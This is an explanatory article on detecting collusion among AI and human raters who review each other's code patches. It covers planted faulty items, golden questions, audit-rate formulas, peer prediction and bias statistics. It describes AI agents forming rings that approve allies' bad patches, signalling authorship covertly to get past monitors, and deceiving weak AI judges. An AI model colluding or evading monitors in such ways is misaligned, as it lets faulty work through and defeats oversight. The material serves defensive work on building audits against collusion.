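An error in the answer key could make an honest reviewer a suspect. To confirm that the bad version is faulty, the operator should run a test that it fails and the good version passes. The good version is harder to confirm because passing tests can't prove that a patch has no faults. If A rejects a "good" patch by H because of a real bug that everyone else missed, the operator would mistake a careful review for hostility. Two engineers should therefore review each item separately, without knowing whether it is the altered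 version, and the operator should discard any item on which they disagree. If a rater later gives a specific reason for objecting to an item, someone should check that reason before counting the result.

The operator also has to decide how many of the items should be bad. If all of them are, a reviewer who rejects everything gets a perfect record. A run of bad patches under C's name would also make C's work look worse. If A has reviewed ten real patches by C, two of them bad, five planted bad patches would raise the share of bad work from 20% to 47%. With five good ones as well, it would be 35%. Planting four good patches for each bad one would keep it at 20%, but most of the effort would go into items that leave little room for favouritism.

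A change in C's apparent quality could distort the measurement. If C's work seems to have become terrible, A may stop favouring this ally, and the operator would then record a smaller gap than existed before the test. Seeding equal numbers of good and bad items over a long period is a reasonable compromise.

### Golden questions when no test can settle the answer

For essays, chatbot answers and much other work, no test can prove an item good or bad. Liu and colleagues faced this problem with preference data, where people choose the better of two answers to the same prompt. Careful people often disagree, so if an annotator picks the less popular answer on a question that splits opinion almost evenly, the company can't tell whether they thought about it or clicked at random.

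Liu and colleagues look for the pairs that leave the least room for disagreement. A reward model, a model trained to predict people's preferences, estimates the probability p that people would prefer the first answer. The certainty of a pair is |p − ½|, so a pair with p = 0.97 has a certainty of 0.47, close to the maximum of 0.5, while one with p = 0.55 has only 0.05. The program ranks the pairs and keeps the most certain ones, and human experts can then weed out mistakes. They recommend using between a few tens and a hundred golden questions. These questions come from the data that annotators are already labelling, so they have the same format as the other items.

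The researchers checked the method on six existing datasets. For most of them, the reward model's prediction matched the human label on more than 90% of the pairs in its most certain 10%. Up to one in ten of these answers is still wrong or disputable, so the experts' check is worthwhile. It matters even more when the raters are AI agents, because a reward model may make the same errors as they do, and with high certainty.

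In an experiment with 90 people on the research platform Prolific, Liu and colleagues compared these golden questions with a common survey check, an item that tells people to "select the first option". For each type of check, they compared accuracy on the ordinary questions between annotators who answered every check correctly and those who made at least one mistake. The difference was larger with the golden questions. The paper suggests that golden questions influence behaviour more, but the result more directly shows that they are better at telling careful annotators from careless ones, since even a barely attentive annotator can follow an instruction to pick the first option.

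The paper's mathematical part models annotators who adjust their effort in response to the check. The company pays a bonus if an annotator's estimated quality passes a threshold. If effort were fixed, the role of luck in who passes would shrink exponentially as the number of golden questions, n, grew. But an annotator who knows that a longer test is more reliable can relax until their quality is only just above the threshold, where luck still matters. The variance of the result then shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(n log n). Going from 25 to 100 questions would cut it by a factor of about 2.4, if the formula holds for such small numbers. A ring could similarly keep its favours just below the level the operator treats as suspicious.

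For the two-by-two design, the operator needs some pairs or essays that are certainly bad and others that are certainly good. It might be better to take the bad ones from just below the top of the ranking, where an ally could still plausibly approve them.

### What makes an ally convincing

A name or team badge alone may not trigger favouritism. In Chen (2026), *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, eight AI agents in two arbitrary groups, such as Blue and Gold, played ten rounds of a points-sharing game. Each agent then divided ten points between a member of its own group and a member of the other. When agents could keep points for themselves, the group label alone produced only about two points of favouritism. A shared history added 3.5 to 8 points in 11 of the 15 OpenAI models tested.

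When the agents had nothing to lose, the label alone made a difference of six to nine points on many of the models, and history added little. A check that the rater believes has no consequences could therefore misrepresent how it behaves in real reviews. A plainer version of the prompt also removed the effect of history on GPT-4.1 mini, so the name on a planted patch should appear exactly where it does on a real one.

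Some of the newest models (GPT-6 Astra, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5) split the points almost evenly whatever the history. But Astra did take sides when Chen gave it an invented history in which the groups strongly favoured their own members, so an even split in one setting doesn't guarantee one in another.

Running on the same model appears to create only a weak tie between agents. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) found that models gave in to a majority of their peers 13.3% of the time when the peers had no stated identity and 16.4% when they belonged to the model's own family, a difference that chance could explain. The company should therefore use the name of an agent with which A has actually exchanged favours, and A should still have its memory of those exchanges during the test.

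### Putting work under an ally's name

The operator now has a bad patch and needs A to believe that C wrote it. There are four ways to do this:

| Method | What A wrongly believes | Risk to the author | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alter a copy of C's real patch | C wrote the faulty line | C takes the blame for one fault | A asks C about the line |
| Enlist C | C submitted the patch as real work | Small, if C agreed freely | C warns A |
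| Put C's name on someone else's patch | C wrote the patch | C takes the blame for the whole patch | The style is wrong, or C denies writing it |
| Invent a newcomer from C's group | The newcomer exists | None | A doesn't favour newcomers |

Adding a fault to one of C's real patches involves a small lie and produces a convincing item, since everything else in the patch is C's own work. The real patch should go to other reviewers as usual, so that C doesn't lose time or budget to the test.

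Enlisting C is the most honest method with regard to the author, but C may be part of the ring and have a strong reason to warn A. The method works better when the favouritism runs only one way, as when a reviewer is soft on a friend who never asked for it. C shouldn't ask A for leniency during the test, because if A gave in, the operator would have measured A's response to pressure instead of favouritism. With AI agents, the company can run a separate copy of C, tell it to write a faulty patch and cut off its contact with A.

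A false byline takes the least effort and gives the operator the most control, because the same patch can go out under any name. It also does the most harm. Even if C turns out to be innocent, A will have seen bad work under C's name. The design also needs bad patches under the name of H, whom nobody suspects. An honest reviewer will mark those patches down and may think less of H. If approvals determine pay or computing budget, H could lose out because of work H never saw.

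False bylines did not harm the named authors in the experiments of Chae and colleagues and Saraf and colleagues, because the judges were models answering separate prompts and no author had a record to protect. They could do harm in a workplace or at a scientific conference, so the operator should tell everyone in advance that tests may use altered work under participants' names, and let authors opt out. Scores on planted items should never enter an author's record. Only the rater under test should see the false byline, and the operator should tell that rater the truth after the test, though the rater may still keep some of the bad impression of the author.

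Using a newcomer avoids most of these problems. In Chen's experiment, agents that had played ten rounds also favoured new members of their own group whom they had never met. For GPT-4.1 mini, this history added 3.5 points of favouritism towards newcomers, compared with 3.8 towards familiar members. The company could create a thirteenth agent, M, on the same team as B and C, and a fourteenth, N, on a team with no connection to the ring. Bad patches from M and N would harm nobody's reputation. This only works if A favours members of a visible group. A ring of three individuals who trade approvals has no reason to help M, so a fair review of M's patch would not clear A.

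For AI raters, the company can go further and test a copy of A, with A's memory and instructions, in a closed environment, so the real A never forms a false opinion of C or H. The company can't do this with people, and showing them a false byline is hard to justify unless there are already grounds for suspicion and gentler methods have failed.

### Keeping planted faults out of production

If the test succeeds, A approves the bad patch, and the company's system would normally add it to the product. The safest arrangement is to show A the usual confirmation but apply the patch only to a disposable copy of the code. As a second barrier, the program that merges patches should keep a private list of planted items and block them regardless of the verdicts. The operator shouldn't rely on the other two reviewers to stop a planted patch, because one of them may be B.

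Even if the operator blocks the merge, another agent may read the approved patch and build on it, or copy the faulty comparison into its own work. The operator should therefore withdraw planted patches soon after the verdict and search for copies. Choosing faults that would do little damage if they escaped also helps. A missed discount on orders of exactly £100 and a hole in the login system can both show whether A covers for C, but the login hole could do far more harm.

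Other kinds of work have the same problem. Deliberately wrong labels have to be removed from a training dataset before anyone trains on it, and fake papers from a conference's list before the organisers count acceptances.

### Hiding names

Hiding authors' names works well against favouritism that depends on knowing who the author is. The Tribe Coefficient fell close to zero when Lei and colleagues removed the personas. Raters who can't see names can also be accurate. In a test by Margalit and colleagues on 264 factual questions, the scores that models gave each other without names had a correlation of 0.90 with the models' true accuracy.

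None of those models had agreed to help each other. Members of a ring can identify themselves to each other even when names are removed. C might always call a temporary variable "tmp7", or send A a message about a patch for the discount rule. In a group of twelve, A may already know who works on what and need no signal. Authors also leave traces without planning to. In the story experiment, a simple program could tell which of ten models had made a selection with 50.7% accuracy, about five times the rate of guessing, even though the models had written nothing. But the judges didn't favour their own selections when they saw no labels, so raters won't necessarily use a trace that a program can find.

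The operator can remove some signals by rewriting the work. Chae and colleagues had a separate model rewrite all the research proposals in the same style before the judges saw them. A formatting program can standardize spacing and variable names in code. But it can't disguise the subject of the patch, and a model that rewrites code more thoroughly might remove a fault or add one.

Hiding names also allows a test that needs no planted faults or false bylines. The company hides the author on most real patches and shows it on a random selection. Because the selection is random, the two groups should be about equally good, and any difference in A's approval rate for C's work comes from the name. This difference is smaller than the one planted patches would produce. If two in ten of C's patches are bad, A would approve 80% of C's patches without the name and 100% with it, a gap of 20 percentage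 points. The same favouritism would produce a gap of 100 points on planted patches that are all bad. If C secretly signals authorship to A, A will approve everything in both groups and the gap will be zero.

The two-by-two design can also test a suspected signal in place of a name. The operator writes good and bad patches, adds the variable "tmp7" to half of each, and sends them all to A without an author's name. If A rejects the bad patches that lack the variable and approves those that contain it, the operator has found the signal without putting anyone's name on bad work.

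## Random audits of real ratings by trusted evaluators

A spot check doesn't require a planted fault or a false byline. But the engineer has time to check only some of the patches, so the company has to choose an audit rate. If A's reward depends on matching the engineer's verdict, audits can influence many more reviews than they cover, because A doesn't know in advance which ones the engineer will check.

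### The smallest audit rate that makes effort worthwhile

Gao and colleagues worked out this rate for students who grade each other's essays, with teaching assistants as the trusted evaluators. The operator audits each rating with probability p. In an audit, the rater's reward depends on how the rating compares with the trusted evaluator's. Otherwise, the rater gets a constant reward W.

Reading the work properly costs the rater effort c. Let H be the expected audit reward of a rater who reads the work and reports honestly, and let L be the highest expected audit reward available to a rater who doesn't read it. The expected payoffs are:

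- with effort: pH + (1 − p)W − c
- without effort: pL + (1 − p)W

The constant reward cancels out, so effort pays at least as well as no effort when p(H − L) ≥ c. The smallest sufficient rate is therefore:

p = c / (H − L)

Suppose a match is worth 10 points to A, and the effort of reading a patch is equivalent to losing 1 point. A's verdict matches the engineer's 90% of the time if A reads the patch and 50% of the time if A guesses. H is 9 and L is 5, so p = 1 / (9 − 5) = 0.25. If the engineer audits slightly more than a quarter of the reviews, A does better by reading every patch.

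Honest effort is then a dominant strategy, meaning it is A's best choice whatever the other raters do. Agreeing on their verdicts doesn't help A, B and C, because the company never compares their verdicts with each other. *Proof of Sampling* (2024) applies random checks to networks in which independent computers run AI models for customers, also to make honesty each participant's best choice.

The result assumes that raters care only about their average reward, not about risk, and that each uses the same strategy for every item. The trusted evaluator may make mistakes but must not be biased, and the operator must not mind how many points it hands out. The result also assumes that raters have nothing to gain from a wrong verdict, which is false for a colluding ring.

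### The rate that stops a favour

Gao and colleagues did not study favours between raters, but it is simple to extend their formula to include them. Suppose C has told A that a patch is bad. Approving it takes no work and earns A a favour from C worth 3 points. To reject it, A has to find and describe the fault, which costs 1 point. A rejection would match the engineer's verdict 90% of the time, and an approval 10% of the time. A's expected payoffs are:

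- honest rejection: 9p + (1 − p)W − 1
- approval as a favour: 1p + (1 − p)W + 3

A does at least as well by being honest when 8p ≥ 4, so the engineer has to audit at least half of these reviews. If A could reject the patch without doing any work, only the favour would count, and the minimum audit rate would be 3/8, or 37.5%.

If a company audited 30% of reviews, A, B and C would therefore review strangers' work carefully but keep approving each other's bad patches. If the company already suspected them, it could audit half of A's 20 reviews of B and C and a quarter of A's other 90 reviews. That comes to about 33 audits, compared with 55 if it audited half of all A's reviews.

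### Larger stakes and their limits

The operator can audit less often if each audit matters more. This table uses the same match rates and costs and assumes that the favour is still worth 3 points:

| Points for a match | Rate that deters guessing | Rate that deters the favour |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25% | 50% |
| 20 | 12.5% | 25% |
| 50 | 5% | 10% |
| 100 | 2.5% | 5% |

*Spot Check Equivalence* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) points out that most real systems can't pay people less than nothing. A teacher can't take away more than the share of the course grade set aside for peer grading, and an agent with 40 points of computing budget can't lose 100. This limits how far the company can raise the stakes to make up for auditing only, say, one review in a thousand.

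Rare audits with large stakes are also hard on honest raters. Suppose A reads all of 100 patches carefully, and 10% of A's verdicts would not match the engineer's. With 10 points at stake on each audit and a 25% audit rate, A would lose about 25 points on average. With 100 points at stake and a 2.5% rate, the average loss is the same, but about four in five honest raters like A would lose nothing and the rest would lose 100 points or more. Burrell and Schoenebeck (2022), in *Measurement Integrity in Peer Prediction*, make a similar point about grades: an 80% chance of an A and a 20% chance of an F is not the same as a B.

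Raters also have to believe in the audits. At an audit rate of 2.5%, A could inflate 20 scores and have a 60% chance that none of them are audited. Marinovic and Szydlowski, who study manipulation under uncertain monitoring, argue that people who repeatedly get away with it come to think the monitor is ineffective and manipulate more. The company should therefore announce the audit rate and publish how many audits it has done.

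Not everyone responds to monitoring as the formula assumes. In a call-centre experiment reported in *Monitoring, Motivation, and Management* (Nagin, Rebitzer and colleagues, 2002), many employees did not react to changes in the monitoring rate. AI agents may not react much to a warning alone either. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) reports that telling agents about monitoring generally reduced collusion only slightly, and increased it in one condition. But a warning is weaker than actually winning or losing a reward, and the agents in the verification game did change their behaviour in response to points.

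### When most of the work is good

The 50% figure for a rater who guesses is too low for the company's codebase, where eight patches in ten are good. Suppose that A and the engineer are each right 90% of the time and make their mistakes independently. If A reads the patches, their verdicts match 82% of the time. If A approves everything unread, they match whenever the engineer approves, which is 74% of the time. At 10 points per match, reading earns only 0.8 points more per audit but costs 1 point, so A does better by not reading even if every patch is audited.

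*It Takes Two* (2024) proves that no payment rule can make checking the best choice for someone who verifies computations on a blockchain when everyone else is honest. If all the work is submitted honestly, a verifier who reports "success" without looking gets the same outcome as one who checks, and does less work.

Raising the reward to 25 points makes the difference 2 points, so an audit rate of 50% is enough. Another option is to subtract the agreement expected by chance, as Gao and colleagues do with a rule adapted from work by Dasgupta and Ghosh. Under such a rule, A gets 10 points if its verdict on the audited patch matches the engineer's, but loses 10 if its verdict on a second patch matches the engineer's verdict on an unrelated third one. A rater that approves everything gains and loses equally often, so its expected reward is zero. A careful rater matches 82% of the time on the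 same patch and about 62% on unrelated ones, so its expected reward is about 2 points. The required audit rate is then about 49%, without raising the reward.

Seeded items help here too. If half of them are good and half are bad, blind approval is right only 50% of the time, as in the original example. The company could then replace some of the engineer's audits with seeded patches, as long as A can't recognise them.

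### Why paying raters to agree makes matters worse

Peer prediction seems cheaper than audits because it doesn't need an engineer. Suppose the company gives a reviewer 10 points whenever their verdict matches that of another reviewer chosen at random. Two careful reviewers who are each right 90% of the time agree on 82% of patches, so each expects 8.2 points, or 7.2 after subtracting 1 for effort.

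Suppose all the reviewers approve patches under 100 lines and reject longer ones. They always agree, so they earn 10 points without reading anything. If half of the patches are short and length is unrelated to quality, a lone reviewer who reads the code matches the others half the time and earns 5 − 1 = 4 points, so no reviewer gains by being the only one to read it.

Economists call a situation an equilibrium if no participant can do better by changing strategy alone. Careful reading and the length rule are both equilibria here, but every rater does better under the length rule. Gao and colleagues call length a low-quality signal because raters can see it at a glance but the operator can learn little from it about the quality of the work. A ring can use the author's name in the same way, so A and B can agree on every patch by C without discussing any of them.

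Raters don't need to agree on the signal beforehand. Students in a large class might not all pick the same superficial feature of an essay, but Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2020) suggest in *Incentivizing Evaluation with Peer Prediction and Limited Access to Ground Truth* that students who combine several such features could still arrive at similar grades.

More elaborate rules subtract chance agreement, as the audit reward above does, but in this example the length rule would still earn more than careful reading. If half of the patches are good, two raters would agree on unrelated patches 50% of the time under either strategy. After subtracting that chance agreement, the length rule would earn 5 points and careful reading would earn 3.2 − 1 = 2.2.

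Gao and colleagues prove that the problem is general. Their theorems cover "universal" rules, which calculate payments from the raters' reports alone, work for any group of three or more, and don't require the operator to know how raters' impressions are distributed. Theorem 1 states that every such rule has settings in which honest reporting isn't the best equilibrium for all the raters. Reports alone don't show whether they reflect quality or something else, so the rule may pay raters more for reporting something else.

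Theorem 2 also accounts for effort. It shows that for any universal rule, there is a setting in which every rater is strictly better off in an equilibrium based on a low-effort signal. The proof uses a low-effort signal with exactly the same pattern of agreement as careful judgements, so raters receive the same payments for less effort.

In the example, auditing some reviews and using peer prediction for the rest requires more audits than giving unaudited reviews a constant reward. Suppose the engineer makes no mistakes and unaudited reviewers earn 10 points for matching a peer. If everyone else used the length rule, a reviewer would switch to reading only if the audit rate was at least 67%. At 48%, reviewers would do better if they all switched to reading together, but none of them would want to switch first. With a constant reward, an audit rate of 25% is enough.

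Theorem 3 generalises this result. If, without audits and even with free effort, the low-effort equilibrium exists and pays everyone better than honesty, the combined method needs at least as many audits as the simple one. Peer prediction gives raters a reason to stay with the group, and audits have to overcome that incentive. Gao and colleagues show that rules from a dozen earlier publications meet the theorem's condition, some of them under an additional technical assumption.

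### Where peer prediction can still help

Xu and colleagues dispute how far this result extends. Gao and colleagues look for the lowest audit rate with rewards of a fixed size, but an operator who can multiply the rewards can change that rate to almost any value. Gao and colleagues also pay for each item separately, whereas a tournament, which pays raters by rank, often motivates effort at lower cost. And they assume that all raters who make no effort see exactly the same signal.

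Xu and colleagues propose a common measure for peer prediction rules, called spot check equivalence. It is the share of tasks that the operator would have to check against true answers to motivate raters as well as the rule does. A value of 0 means the rule is no better than paying at random, and a value of 1 means it is as good as checking every task.

In a simulation, 50 raters each did 50 of 500 tasks and received rewards based on rank. Two simple agreement rules were better at eliciting an effort level of 0.6, on a scale from 0 to 1, than checking 60% of the tasks. Several more sophisticated rules did slightly worse than checking 50%. Peer prediction was much less effective when the other raters made little effort, because their reports were too noisy to serve as a standard.

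The simulated raters honestly reported whatever they saw and had no shared shortcut. The results are therefore reassuring for an operator whose raters are lazy in unrelated ways, but they don't apply to A, B and C. Xu and colleagues say that Gao and colleagues' criticism may still be strong wherever raters have signals that take little effort to observe. Their example is people who label AI answers and find it easier to judge whether an answer sounds authoritative than whether it is true.

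An operator who knows which shortcut workers are taking can adjust for it. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, studied workers who copy their answers from a chatbot. The operator puts the same questions to a chatbot and groups the questions by the chatbot's answer. Within each group, a worker gains credit when their answer matches another worker's answer to the same question, and loses credit when it matches another worker's answer to a different question. Workers who only copy the chatbot gain as much credit as they lose, so their score is close to zero.

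A company could similarly group patches by author. A and B would then get no credit for approving everything by C, but they wouldn't lose anything either, so the favour would still be worth doing. Zhang and colleagues also tested their assumptions on two sets of subjective labels and five types of language model. They found the method suitable for workers who guess or copy on some questions. Workers who first form an honest opinion and then decide whether to misreport it are harder to catch, and the operator may need many true answers to catch them.

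The size of the ring also matters. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, scored language models by how much each one's answer helped a separate model predict the others' answers. In one test, deceptive models scored lower than honest ones while they were a minority, but higher once they made up at least half the group. With a much smaller predicting model, honest answers still scored higher when most participants were deceptive, so the threshold isn't universal. Audits have no such threshold, because the company compares each rater only with the engineer.

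### Auditing approvals and rejections at different rates

So far, the audit rate has been the same for every verdict. Zarkoob, Fu and Leyton-Brown (2020), in *Report-Sensitive Spot-Checking in Peer-Grading Systems*, show that the trusted evaluator can often do less work if the rate depends on the reported grade. In their setup, there are two possible grades, and a rater receives R points if an audit finds that their grade matches the evaluator's. Raters receive nothing otherwise, so they can earn points only when they are audited.

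In terms of patches, let P(approve) be the share that a careful reviewer approves. Let P(approve | approve) be the probability that the engineer approves a patch, given that a careful reviewer did. The best audit rates are:

- for approvals: (c/R) / [P(reject | reject) − P(reject)]
- for rejections: (c/R) / [P(approve | approve) − P(approve)]

At the company, 80% of patches are good, the reviewers and the engineer are each 90% accurate, and the reward is 25 times the cost of effort. A careful reviewer approves 74% of patches. The formulas give an audit rate of about 10% for approvals and 29% for rejections.

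A rater who approves everything unread would match the engineer 74% of the time but rarely be audited. One who rejects everything would be audited more often but match only 26% of the time. Both would earn R on about 7.5% of reviews, so neither strategy is better. If approvals and rejections were audited at the same rate, blind approval would be much more rewarding, and the operator would have to raise the audit rate for everyone to counter it.

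With these figures and three raters per item, Zarkoob and colleagues calculate that the evaluator's workload falls from 50% of items to 18%. With ten raters per item, it falls only to 23%, because at least one of them is more likely to give the rarer grade. If both grades are equally common, the method doesn't reduce the workload. The method can also work with smaller rewards. R has to be at least 12.5 times the cost of effort here with a single rate, compared with about 7.2 times when the rates differ.

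If the engineer has already rated a patch because D rejected it, the company should sometimes not compare that rating with E's approval, even though the comparison would cost nothing. Making the comparison every time would raise the audit rate for approvals, and blind approval would pay better again.

This scheme audits approvals less than rejections, which may be a drawback for a company that wants to expose a ring, since the ring does its damage through approvals. A different payment rule would reverse the rates. If unaudited raters got the full R points and lost them only for a mismatch in an audit, being audited could only hurt them. Zarkoob and colleagues don't cover this case, but the same algebra swaps the two rates, to 29% for approvals and 10% for rejections. With three reviewers per patch, the engineer would rate about 26% of patches, which is still roughly half the workload of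 a single audit rate.

These are the minimum rates under either payment rule, and at these rates reading a patch pays A no more than approving it blindly. Even a small favour from C would persuade A to approve C's patches unread, so the company would need to audit approvals more often than these minimums. It should also choose some audits completely at random. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) recommends random audits alongside those triggered by suspicious patterns, so that agents can't learn to behave well only when they expect scrutiny.

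### Raters with different costs and abilities

Wang, An and Jiang (2018), in *Optimal Spot-Checking for Improving Evaluation Accuracy of Peer Grading Systems*, study how a teacher should allocate a fixed number of audits when raters differ in effort cost and accuracy. In their model, each rater has a critical audit rate for each item, equal to the effort cost divided by the reward. A rater audited below this rate makes no effort, and one audited above it grades diligently.

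Suppose D and E each have a cost of 1 point, F has a cost of 4, and the reward is 10. A 10% chance of auditing a patch is enough to motivate D and E, but F needs 40%. The extra 30 percentage points could instead raise three other patches from zero to 10%, which might motivate six reviewers like D and E. Spreading the audits evenly can be even worse, because a rate of 8% on every patch would motivate nobody.

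The best choice also depends on each rater's accuracy and how many others are rating the same item. Wang and colleagues prove that finding the best allocation is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on all large cases. Their approximate algorithm mostly considers rates that are just high enough to motivate another rater. Any leftover budget that can't motivate anyone else should go to the item whose combined rating is most likely to be wrong.

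Their model assumes that the teacher can see whether a student made an effort, for instance from written comments. This makes it less useful against collusion, because a company that rewarded effort would pay A in full even if A studied C's patch carefully, found the fault and approved it anyway.

### Mistakes by the trusted evaluator

Gao and colleagues allow the trusted evaluator to make mistakes, but mistakes make audits less effective. Suppose careful reviewers are always right, so that any mismatch with them is the engineer's fault. The two original examples then describe an engineer who is right 90% of the time. Changing that figure, with 10 points for a match, gives these rates:

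| Engineer's accuracy | Rate that deters guessing | Rate that deters the favour |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | 40% |
| 90% | 25% | 50% |
| 80% | 33% | 67% |
| 70% | 50% | 100% |
| 60% | 100% | No rate is enough |

The table assumes that the engineer's mistakes are random. A consistent bias is worse, because raters can learn it. If the engineer approves any patch that passes its tests, A will earn the most by doing the same, and more audits will strengthen the habit. An AI evaluator that runs on the same model as the raters could cause a similar problem, since it would tend to confirm the mistakes they share.

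A weak AI evaluator may also fall for a persuasive argument. Qiu and colleagues found that AI judges did worse than random guessing when they judged deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size. Those judges were small models that scored answers to questions, so the ratio may not hold for code review. The evaluator should still rate the patch before it sees A's review, especially because some models have invented technical reasons for a false verdict.

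### The evaluator's workload

If each of the twelve agents has reviewed 110 patches, there are 1,320 reviews, three for each of 440 patches. Suppose the company audits 25% of the reviews and selects each one separately. The engineer then has to rate every patch with at least one selected review, which is about 58% of them, or 254 patches. If the company instead selects 25% of the patches and compares all three reviews of each with the engineer's verdict, each reviewer is audited at the same rate, but the engineer rates only 110 patches. At half an hour per patch, this saves about 72 hours.

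Raters can also do some of the auditing. Gao and colleagues describe a design by de Alfaro and colleagues (2015) in which teaching assistants audit only the students at the top of a tree, and each layer of students then serves as the standard for the layer below. *Monitoring Hierarchies in Knowledge Production* (2026) recommends a chain that starts with the person whose work is easiest for the person in charge to check. The first person's judgement can then help to monitor the next person, and so on.

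Both designs save the engineer's time but give raters power over each other. If B is above A in the tree, A's favour to C will go unnoticed. *Monitoring Hierarchies in Knowledge Production* leaves collusion out of its analysis but warns that people might bribe their evaluators if side payments are possible. It suggests that those higher in the chain may need incentives that outweigh the largest bribe on offer.

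### Capture of the trusted evaluator

The engineer could be open to bribes too. If A loses 10 points for a mismatch, A would gain by bribing the engineer with anything less than 10 points to report a match. If a second engineer re-rates one in five of the audited patches, the penalty for a false report would have to exceed 50 points to make a 10-point bribe unattractive. A friendly engineer might report a match without a bribe, and one whose bonus depends on shipping features quickly has a reason to be as lenient as the ring.

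Rahman (2012), in *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?*, proposes a contract that gives monitors a reason to do their job even when their observations are private and take effort. The company can test its own monitor simply by including some planted patches among the engineer's audits. It can also hide the names of the author and the reviewers from the engineer, and have a program choose the patches so that the engineer can't avoid awkward ones.

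A panel is harder to corrupt than one person, but only if its members benefit from being honest. *Sealing the Audit-Runtime Gap for LLM Skills* (2026) simulates 20 auditors, 15 honest and five malicious, who check add-on skills for AI models in random panels of five, one panel per round. If such panels decided by majority vote, the malicious auditors would control about 7% of them. Auditors gained or lost stake and reputation depending on how they voted. After 600 rounds, the honest auditors' stake had grown from 100 to 189 units, and auditors who were right 80% of the time had 148, while the malicious ones had almost nothing left. The scheme can therefore tolerate ordinary mistakes, which matters for a company that doesn't want to lose a good engineer over a few wrong verdicts.

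## How many checks are needed and how to read them

Even with a well-chosen audit rate, the operator must decide what to conclude when a rater gets three checks wrong. Careful raters make mistakes, and guessers are sometimes lucky, so the operator will confuse the two more often when each rater gets fewer checks.

### Pass marks and base rates

The simplest rule is a pass mark. CrowdFlower required workers to get at least 70% of its gold questions right, according to *SemStyle* (2018), a study of image captions that used the platform. With 10 seeded items, half good and half bad, a rater needs at least 7 correct verdicts to pass. A rater who guesses has a 17% chance of passing, and a rater who is right 90% of the time has a 1.3% chance of failing.

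Those error rates look acceptable, but they can mislead when few raters are bad. Suppose that 20 out of 1,000 raters guess and the rest are right 90% of the time:

| | 10 items, pass mark 7 | 20 items, pass mark 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Guessers who fail (of 20) | 17 | 19 |
| Honest raters who fail (of 980) | 13 | 2 |
| Share of failures that are guessers | 57% | 89% |

With 10 items, 43% of the raters who fail are honest, because honest raters outnumber guessers by 49 to 1. If only two of the 1,000 raters guessed, nearly 90% of those who fail would be honest. The operator therefore needs at least a rough estimate of how common bad raters are before interpreting a failure.

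The longer test catches only about two more guessers but spares about ten honest raters, and it takes 10,000 more seeded items. Giving ten new items only to the 29 or so raters who failed the first test would take about 290 extra items. About 14 guessers would fail again, and probably no honest raters would, though a retest won't help an honest rater who misunderstood the instructions and makes the same mistake twice. The retest items have to be new. CrowdFlower never showed a worker the same gold question twice, so its supply of gold questions limited how much work each person could do.

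A pass mark is a poor way to find a colluder. If two of the ten items were bad patches under C's name, and A approved both but judged the other eight correctly, A would score 8 and pass.

### Comparing a rater's verdicts on allies and strangers

To find A, the company has to compare cells of the two-by-two design, where a cell is one combination of quality and name. Suppose A receives five bad patches under C's name and five under H's, and approves all of C's and none of H's. If the name made no difference, A's five approvals would be equally likely to fall on any five of the ten patches. There are 252 ways to choose five from ten, so this split would happen by chance once in 252 tests, or 0.4% of the time. With three patches per cell, the same kind of split would happen once in 20 tests.

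Real raters are less consistent. If A approves 90% of bad patches from allies and 10% of those from strangers, five patches per cell give a 74% chance of a result that would occur by luck alone less than 5% of the time. Six patches per cell raise that chance to 89%.

Smaller gaps take many more patches. If a is the approval rate for allies' bad work and s is the rate for strangers', the number needed in each cell is roughly:

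n = 6.18 × [a(1 − a) + s(1 − s)] / (a − s)²

The constant 6.18 gives a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real gap. For a rater who approves 20% of strangers' bad patches:

| Allies' bad patches approved | Gap (percentage points) | Patches per cell |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40 | 16 |
| 40% | 20 | 62 |
| 30% | 10 | 229 |
| 25% | 5 | 860 |

Detecting a gap half as large takes roughly four times as many patches. A has reviewed only 110 patches, so the company cannot realistically prove a 10-point gap for A alone. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) notes that practitioners commonly recommend test suites of 10 to 50 cases. Fifty cases split between two cells could reveal a 40-point gap but would often miss a 20-point one.

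Scores contain more information than approvals. Suppose A's scores for similar patches have a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The required number of patches per cell is about 12.4 × 1.5² divided by the square of the gap. Detecting A's 4.5-point gap on bad work would take only two patches per cell, although the formula underestimates the number needed when samples are this small. Detecting a fixed bonus of 1.5 points would take 13 per cell, and a gap of 0.5 points would take 112.

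A rater's typical error may also depend on the quality of the work. *National Bias of International Gymnastics Judges during the 2013–2016 Olympic Cycle* (Heiniger and Mercier, 2018) found that the typical error in men's artistic gymnastics was 0.31 points for a routine worth 7.0 but only 0.09 for one worth 9.5. A bonus of 0.2 points would therefore be smaller than the typical error for the weaker routine but more than twice the typical error for the stronger one. The operator should compare a gap with the typical error for items of similar quality.

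On average, these judges gave gymnasts from their own country a bonus of 0.43 times the typical error. By the same arithmetic as above, exposing a judge with average bias would take about 34 marks given to compatriots. Only 909 of the 46,748 marks were of this kind. The judges who stood out individually had either a very large bias or many marks for compatriots.

### When allies' work really is better

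Planted patches have the same quality under both names, but real patches may not, so an operator who relies on spot checks could think a rater is showing favouritism when the work is better. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, show how large this error can be. They had models from four families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi) compare pairs of answers, and calculated how much support each judge gave each family.

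Subtracting a judge's support for other families from its support for its own mixes bias with differences in answer quality. By this measure, the Qwen judge appeared to favor its own family by 16 percentage points and the Yi judge appeared unbiased, but Qwen's answers were the best of the four and Yi's were the worst. When the researchers instead compared how different judges treated the same family's answers, Qwen and Yi each gave their own family an extra 7.6 points. For the company, this means comparing A's scores for C's real patches with D's scores for the same patches, as well as with A's scores for H. *Play Favorites* (2025) similarly uses a regression model to account for some judges being more generous than others.

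The extra support ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 points across all four families, and each estimate used 582 comparisons per combination of judge and family. In a repeat with smaller judges and about a third as many questions, the effects for Qwen and Llama were no longer clearly different from zero. A test of ordinary size can miss real favouritism of a few points.

### Pooling over a suspected ring

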